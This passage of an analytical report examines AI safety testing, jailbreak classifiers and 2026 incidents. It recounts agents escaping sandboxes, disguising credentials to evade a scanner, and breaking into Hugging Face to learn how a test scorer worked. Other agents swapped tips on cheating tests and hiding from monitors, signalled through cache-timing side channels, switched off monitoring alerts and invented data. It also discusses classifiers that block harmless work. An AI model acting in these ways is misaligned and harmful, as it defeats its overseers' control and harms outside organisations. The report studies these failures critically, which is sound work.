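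Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. If a safeguard makes each attack ten times less likely to work, a determined attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work, but a minor one if each attempt is an automated e-mail.

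The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that attempts are independent of one another. Published results show how wrong these assumptions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's first benchmark, and VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer. The remaining rows come from the Opus 5 system card.

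| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, first Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, first Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
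| Opus 5, controlling a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The measured figures are lower because some targets are much weaker than others. In the last row, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The risk is therefore far higher than the 0.54% average for someone who uses the agent only in that scenario, and it may be close to zero for everyone else.

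Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal, as Radware did, is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the formula's figure is too low. But repeating an identical text may add little to the chance of success if the model nearly always reacts to it the same way. In real use, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts also make the operator more likely to notice.

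The expected number of victims does not depend on whether the attack succeeds or fails independently for each person. If an attacker sends one message to 10,000 people whose agents read it, and it works on 1% of those agents, about 100 people lose data.

### Classifiers against jailbreaks

A model that resists prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the content it reads, does not necessarily refuse malicious requests from its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injections at least as well as Opus 5 in every test, but that, when working as an agent, it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

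Anthropic's main repair for the most dangerous jailbreaks is a pair of classifiers that run outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of request that the system should allow or forbid. A model uses the list to write many example conversations, including translated and disguised ones, and engineers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new danger appears, the operator can extend the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

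Anthropic tested an early version in a private bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. This is a sensible target because someone trying to build a weapon needs many answers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, and nobody succeeded.

But this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic adjusted it and tested the result on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 more per 10 million conversations. Running the service took 23.7% more computation.

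For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system of this more practical kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

This is consistent with the result of the private bounty. If skilled attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, that rate could still be one per 1,000 hours even though none were found in 3,000 hours. At that rate, the estimated 3,700 hours the public spent would be expected to produce three or four. The two groups also attacked different systems. Customers would not have accepted the version that nobody broke, so its record was poor evidence of how secure the version they could use would be.

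*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges the request and the answer together. Attackers had exploited the earlier, separate checks by making each part look harmless on its own. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The system also uses probes that read the main model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak. The UK and US government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.

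Anthropic still has to balance missed attacks against needless refusals for each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless work because the model's abilities are more dangerous, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms. A falling jailbreak rate therefore means little without the refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaks to zero.

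### Tests built from real use

Operators increasingly build their tests from real conversations and attacks, hoping these will predict later failures better than invented ones do. The best evidence that they do comes from the study by Williams and colleagues described in the first section. A representative sample of conversations predicted large changes in forbidden content far better than OpenAI's collections of difficult prompts did.

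This result supports a narrower claim than it first appears to, because both sets of prompts came from real use. The difficult prompts were selected from past trouble, while the other set was a representative sample. The benefit seems to have come from sampling conversations in proportion to how often they occur. That helps forecast how often an ordinary user will meet a failure, but it is not obviously the right way to prepare for an attacker, who looks for the rare conversation in which the model fails.

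For attacks, the evidence points partly the other way. The people who wrote last month's attacks had not yet seen this month's repair, so a test built from those attacks can mislead. Google's attack programs were artificial, but their results illustrate the problem. Gemini failed on 18% of old attacks and 94.6% of new ones made with TAP. Old attacks are still worth keeping, because a model that fails on one has certainly got worse.

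Anthropic's tests on elections show that a realistic test can also be too easy to reveal a model's weaknesses. One test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests modelled on patterns in real use. Opus 5 handled every harmful request correctly, and other recent models scored at least 99%. A newer test has twelve scenarios in which simulated users escalate their demands over several messages. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of those conversations.

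Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison for security failures. An operator could make one by listing the failures it discovered in the year after a release, then running both kinds of test on the model as released. It could then count how many of those failures each kind of test caught and how many false alarms each raised. Williams and colleagues did something similar for calculator hacking, showing that their simulation would have exposed it in advance, but that is only one failure, and no attacker was trying to hide it.

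## Limited release, pauses and withdrawals

An operator cannot build tests from real use until somebody has used the model, but it can reduce the risk by starting with a limited release and monitoring how people use the model.

A small group of users is likely to reveal common failures but miss rare ones. Suppose 200 employees each run two long sessions a day for 20 working days, for a total of 8,000 sessions. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions should appear about eight times, but one that occurs once in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing. Employees also have little reason to attack the service, so their use is a poor guide to how well it will withstand outsiders who attack it. But they give the model real work and access to real tools, the operator can study their sessions without reading customers' conversations, and withdrawing the model affects few people.

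### A long-running model at OpenAI

In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. On 20 July OpenAI reported that it had paused access because the model had behaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

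One case arose in an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better method. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their work on the public website GitHub. Its sandbox blocked the connection. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published the entry.

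The model followed instructions it had read on the contest's page over those of the people it was working for. The effect resembled a prompt injection, although nobody had planted the instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak revealed only a training technique and did little harm, but a customer's confidential code would have been just as hard to take back.

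In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner recognised a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential to get around the scanner, and stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

### What OpenAI changed before restoring access

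OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use, but gives no figures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so a limit the user set in the first minute might have no effect hours later. Training them to remember instructions helped them stay within those limits.

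The main new safeguard was a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

False alarms are a bigger nuisance in long sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, a session of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. A user who has seen several may start to approve everything. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

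To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The outcome was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

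This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed. If the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, a true miss rate of up to 14% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The company also designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so the replay could not show how well they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. Because the model does not always repeat its earlier actions, an uneventful replay may only mean that it acted differently that time.

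OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Over the several weeks to 20 July, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. All these results come from OpenAI itself. On 20 July, its security staff found evidence linking other agents in its research environment to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted to store copies of software packages. Many of them used the same Artifactory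 login.

In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline that shows several missed opportunities to intervene. The May events happened during training runs, before the test that led to the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left each other requests for missing files in Artifactory, which became a message board | – |
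| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took Artifactory offline, withdrew the agents' logins and installed a rebuilt version |
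| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | Responded to an alert on 19 July, began shutting down the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was probably the best opportunity to act. The responders had already worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. More testing would not have solved this problem, because some employees had the information but it did not reach the people who could act on it.

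The repair also failed less than two days after the rebuilt version came online, when agents reached the internet through a different flaw. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected.

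#### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Working longer also made agents more likely to join the discussion. Removing the impossible tasks beforehand would have been easy, although it might only have delayed the problem.

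The agents had also learned some of this behaviour in training. One training task required a post on a mock social media site to have a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI had not looked for such behaviour in the models' recorded reasoning at the time. When it later did, it found that the behaviour had become more common over the course of a training run.

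OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. A review by two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already discovered how to produce an answer to any task without solving it as intended, and were trying to make these answers look legitimate. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

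Removing the solutions from Hugging Face would have done little to discourage agents that wanted information about the scorer. The outsiders could correct the explanation because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so they did not review the decision of 27 June. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents.

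#### Safeguards that the test lacked

Customers who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, get several protections that these agents did not have, including a system prompt that tells the model to stay within its permitted limits and automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the rate more than a hundredfold. When OpenAI applied automatic review to some of the recorded runs, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions.

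These results make it less likely that a customer's agent would have done the same, but don't rule it out. If a hundredfold reduction applied to the 700 attackers, seven would still remain, and just one agent created the file that first made Hugging Face's servers disclose secret data. OpenAI also chose and scored these experiments itself, after it knew what to look for.

The incident is weak evidence of how often released products misbehave, because no customer was using these agents and the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It does show that testing an unreleased model can harm outsiders, so delaying a release does not remove the danger to them. An operator that switches off a product's safeguards to measure a model's full ability needs stronger containment for the test than for the product.

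#### The plan that followed

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The run on 27 June had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

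OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the responders had also received an alert on 27 June. They need to be willing to stop an expensive run on uncertain evidence, which is harder than detecting a problem. OpenAI is developing a framework that sets out which behaviour requires escalation and who can order a pause, which should make it easier to decide when to stop a run.

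### Pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown in August. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

Another reason, besides the Hugging Face incident, was that OpenAI had determined on 7 August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had to delay many of its training and test runs with Astra until it could move them to more secure systems. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, including some research work that it had not monitored before.

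OpenAI spends roughly another $20 on this monitoring for every $100 of computation that it covers. Such costs help explain why a company might leave its less risky work unmonitored, and why the July agents could work for so long without anyone noticing what they were doing.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The company had designed its new controls so that compromising one system would not be enough to reach the internet, but misconfiguring such controls can defeat that design.

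During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* adds that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in a processor's cache timing. Similar side channels leak users' data, but here the agents at both ends were cooperating. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

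OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

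OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. This should make escapes less likely to harm anyone, but it may make training less like real use. A stored page cannot respond to a visitor or accept a payment, so a model may first encounter pages that can after training, when employees or customers depend on it. This makes close monitoring during internal use more important, and OpenAI's three-stage scheme of November 2026 includes it.

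### Vetted access and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has also limited access by releasing one model in two versions. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. This gives defenders access to the model's full abilities while denying it to most other people.

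Partners who use Mythos 5 cannot reveal much about Fable 5's safeguards, because their version lacks many of them. People started testing those safeguards seriously when the public version appeared. Amazon researchers bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

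The immediate cause of Fable 5's suspension was a government order, prompted by an outside test of the safeguards. The suspension shows that an operator without reliable identity checks may have to withdraw a service completely when the law requires only a partial restriction. It does not show that anyone had used the model to cause harm, or that Anthropic thought it too dangerous to keep in service.

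Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. It also says it designed its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It believes the bypass unlocked only requests within this margin and nothing dangerous.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that this output gave attackers no new ability, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced, since researchers who report a flaw may stop once they have shown that it exists. Anthropic says the technique was narrow. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

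To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences many customers who had nothing to do with the bypass. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by sending blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale could prevent people from overreacting to minor jailbreaks and neglecting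 serious ones, but the companies drafting it sell AI models or services and would benefit from low scores, so governments will probably want to check the scoring themselves.

Restricted access can also look like advertising, because a model that is supposedly too dangerous for the public attracts attention. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) mentions a rumour in Washington that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing. He does not claim to know whether the rumour was true, and he notes that nobody can prove or refute such warnings before release. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's judgment, at least until people they trust outside the company have tested the model.

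### The dispute over learning by release

Operators argue that they have to learn from use because, in OpenAI's words, "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The first section's arithmetic supports this. So does the case of the long-running model, because testers could hardly have listed in advance every restriction that such a model might try to get around.

Thallam attributes the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments, and rejects the explanation that recent models escaped from their tests by outsmarting the people in charge. He argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains more broadly that the industry deals with its problems through "afterthought, rather than forethought".

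Much of the evidence from the Hugging Face incident supports Thallam. Security engineers have long advised against shared logins, but OpenAI removed the one its agents used only after the July outage. The September escape started with a configuration error. When OpenAI tested its defences afterwards, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Delays in releasing corrections are a common failure in software maintenance and have nothing to do with AI.

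Good security practice assumes that some software has undiscovered flaws, and separates systems so that one flaw does not expose the rest. It therefore applies even though, as OpenAI can point out, its agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory that nobody had known about and no standard can list. OpenAI itself concludes that long-established principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, remain vital.

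Old standards would have done less to prevent the agents' behaviour. A better sandbox would have kept the NanoGPT entry off GitHub, but the model would still have ignored its instructions and looked for a way out. Someone had to see this happen to learn that the model needed training to remember instructions. Critics seem to be right that operators could have contained the harm, but some unwanted behaviour becomes apparent only when a model does long, realistic work, as operators say.

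That still does not justify a quick general release. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behavior during limited internal use, and no customers were using the Hugging Face agents. In both cases, the company could have learned the same lessons without exposing the public if it had contained the agents properly. OpenAI itself concludes that access should start small and expand only after it has tested the fixes, a position many critics could accept.

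A stronger argument for general release is that strangers try things that employees and partners do not. The bypass of Fable 5 partly supports this, since it came to light within three days of launch even though Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the previous month. But Amazon's researchers were the kind of outside experts an operator can invite to attack a model before launch. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. General release is more clearly useful for learning how people use or misuse a model outside tests.

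These incidents also create work for organisations other than the developer. Hugging Face had to detect, stop and investigate the attack, although it had no part in the test. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each may have had to check its own systems.

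Operators reply that outsiders benefit too. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory and Brotli to their developers, and the repairs protect companies that have never used its models. It also gave Hugging Face access to its more powerful cyber tools and published an account of the incident. But Hugging Face did not agree to take the risk in exchange for these benefits, and OpenAI could have looked for the same flaws in an isolated copy of the software. When employees test a model in a well-contained environment, most of the harm from a failure falls on the company, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent one.

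## Incident collections, surveys and reporting rules

Most of the incidents described so far involve OpenAI, and in several of them outsiders noticed the problem first. A complete record of incidents across the industry would show how typical these cases are and help developers learn from each other's failures. Several organisations collect incidents, and governments have begun to require reports, but nobody has a complete record yet.

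### How the collections gather cases

The non-profit Partnership on AI helped set up the AI Incident Database. Contributors submit news articles and other public accounts, and editors group accounts of the same event into one incident. The OECD's monitor, which contained the claim that ZombieAgent had led to thefts, is more automated. Software gathers news stories, and a model labels them and writes the summaries.

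The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (both quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). The monitor classed the Deep Research flaw that Radware found as an incident, but by these definitions it was a hazard, because nobody had confirmed a theft.

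The monitor also includes events that few people would call either. One entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), is about a laboratory study in which researchers found and corrected a cause of bad behaviour in models. A count of the entries therefore includes some safety research along with the failures.

Maintainers of incident collections also have to classify each case. In slides on the AI Incident Database for a government workshop, McGregor separates accidents, attacks on an AI system and deliberate misuse. He also counts misuse as a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. OpenAI's image leak was an accident and EchoLeak an attack, but the extortion campaign run through Claude Code belongs under both misuse and security. Two collections that record the same events could therefore publish different totals for each category.

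### Why counts cannot give rates

The think tank CSET (2025) notes that the few independent databases draw mainly on news and other public reports. A failure reaches such a database only if somebody notices it, somebody makes it public and a publication covers it. Suppose 200 failures occur in one year and 10% reach the database, adding 20 entries. The next year there are 400 failures, but companies have become more secretive and only 4% reach it, adding 16 entries. Failures would seem to have decreased even though they doubled. Even a complete count would not give a rate without the number of conversations or agent runs, which operators seldom publish.

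Specialised collections have the same limits. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Of these, 25 (57%) involved both. But deception makes an incident more newsworthy and may also make it harder to detect, so the true share among all such incidents could be higher or lower.

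TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives a different count. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, but his own tally puts the likely total at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. He does not list the cases behind his tally, and his company sells security services, but the gap between the two figures still suggests that the total depends heavily on who is counting.

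### Biases in the research

Published studies are another place to look for typical attacks, but researchers choose their subjects too. Grosse and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, compared their answers with the attacks that researchers study, and found that researchers often assumed attackers had more access to a system than they would have in practice. This finding is now partly out of date, because an attacker needs no special access to email someone whose AI assistant reads the inbox. It still applies to experiments in which the attacker can see a model's internal workings.

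*Chasing Shadows* (December 2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and security, found at least one methodological pitfall in every paper. One pitfall is failing to state exactly which version of a model the researchers tested. Operators update their services often, so without this information other researchers may be unable to repeat the test or tell whether the operator has since fixed a reported flaw.

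### Records that investigators need

News reports rarely contain enough information to establish why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into faults in the system, conditions in its surroundings and errors in how the agent understands or carries out its task. One incident can have several causes. To tell them apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used.

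Suppose a shop's mail agent sends the customer list to a stranger. A journalist could establish that much from the stranger's copy. To find the cause, an investigator would need records such as these:

| Possible cause | Record that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| An e-mail contained a hidden instruction | The text the agent read and the log of its actions |
| The agent misunderstood the shopkeeper | The shopkeeper's request and the agent's recorded reasoning |
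| A connected tool had gained a new function | The tool's version and permissions on that day |
| The software around the model skipped a filter | The code and settings in use on that day |

Public databases usually lack agents' reasoning because developers share information with them voluntarily, and the reasoning may contain confidential material. Reasoning can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its bad behaviour. Nolan reports that OpenAI found in tests that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. A rule requiring companies to keep these records may therefore preserve less useful evidence with each new model.

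The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard about related problems from more than 400 participants at a workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the resulting report describes AI incidents as hard to reproduce and contain. Responders can stop an ordinary intruder by disconnecting one infected computer, but an agent may still have access to a mail account and a cloud service, so they also have to cancel its logins.

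The evidence may belong to several companies. In the shop's case, one might supply the model, another the mail service and a third the software that connects them. Participants therefore wanted contracts to require suppliers to report incidents and preserve evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction. Keeping such evidence also puts privacy at risk, because a mail agent's log may contain much of its owner's correspondence.

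### The wiki incident

An operator with good records may still not tell anyone what they show. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone could edit. For roughly two months they used it to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Nolan reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000.

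When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others about a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly after someone connected with OpenAI's web addresses visited the site. The Nightingale researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it had learned of the incident. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it had kept silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

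Writing on an open wiki is different from breaking into a company's servers, but the wiki's moderators, who did not work for OpenAI, had to clean up after its agents. A research finding normally affects only the people doing the research. Knowing about the episode would also have let other developers check whether their own agents were communicating through public pages.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

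After the Reuters report, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such cases, and on 16 September 2026 it published them as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but that it set no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify outsiders.

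The Hugging Face incident would have been one of these complex cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets deadlines for minor cases but not for those that matter most to outsiders. Large investigations take longer, but OpenAI could promise a short first notice and add details later.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all of them concern unreleased models or training runs. In one case, a model that had to find earnings figures searched public code for exposed API keys and used one without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it invented them. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often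 such incidents happen.

The company also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, but the new approach seems to have made it willing to publish sooner. In October it disclosed that agents working on two coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that monitors its models, although OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for their behaviour yet (Ghaffary 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

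### Late notice to the Australian government

Victims may need to hear about an incident long before the public does. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, 84 days later, according to TechRadar. Until then, OpenAI had given the portal's managers no notice that might have prompted them to check their records or close the route the agents had used.

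Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were slow to detect or confirm incidents. TechRadar also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police and that this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

Such a delay consists of the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. In the 84 days before OpenAI reported the Medicare access, it may have monitored its agents badly, noticed on day 80 and reported quickly, or it may have noticed on day 5 and withheld the news for 79 days. Legal deadlines affect only the time between noticing and reporting. A law that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have made Anthropic report the false tip while nobody at the company knew about it.

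### What the law requires

Laws define reportable incidents differently. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Data-protection law applies to any organisation that holds personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

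| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Mainly death, injury or evidence of catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety incident, under definitions close to California's in the final text | The state government | 72 hours |
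| EU code of practice | A serious incident, such as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to health, rights or property | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU data-protection law | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The data-protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after the company becomes aware; people affected without undue delay |

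Under the AI rules, the reports go to governments, so other developers and the public may learn nothing from a company that fully complies. For example, the European Commission confirmed only after the story became public that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, and it would not say when the report had arrived.

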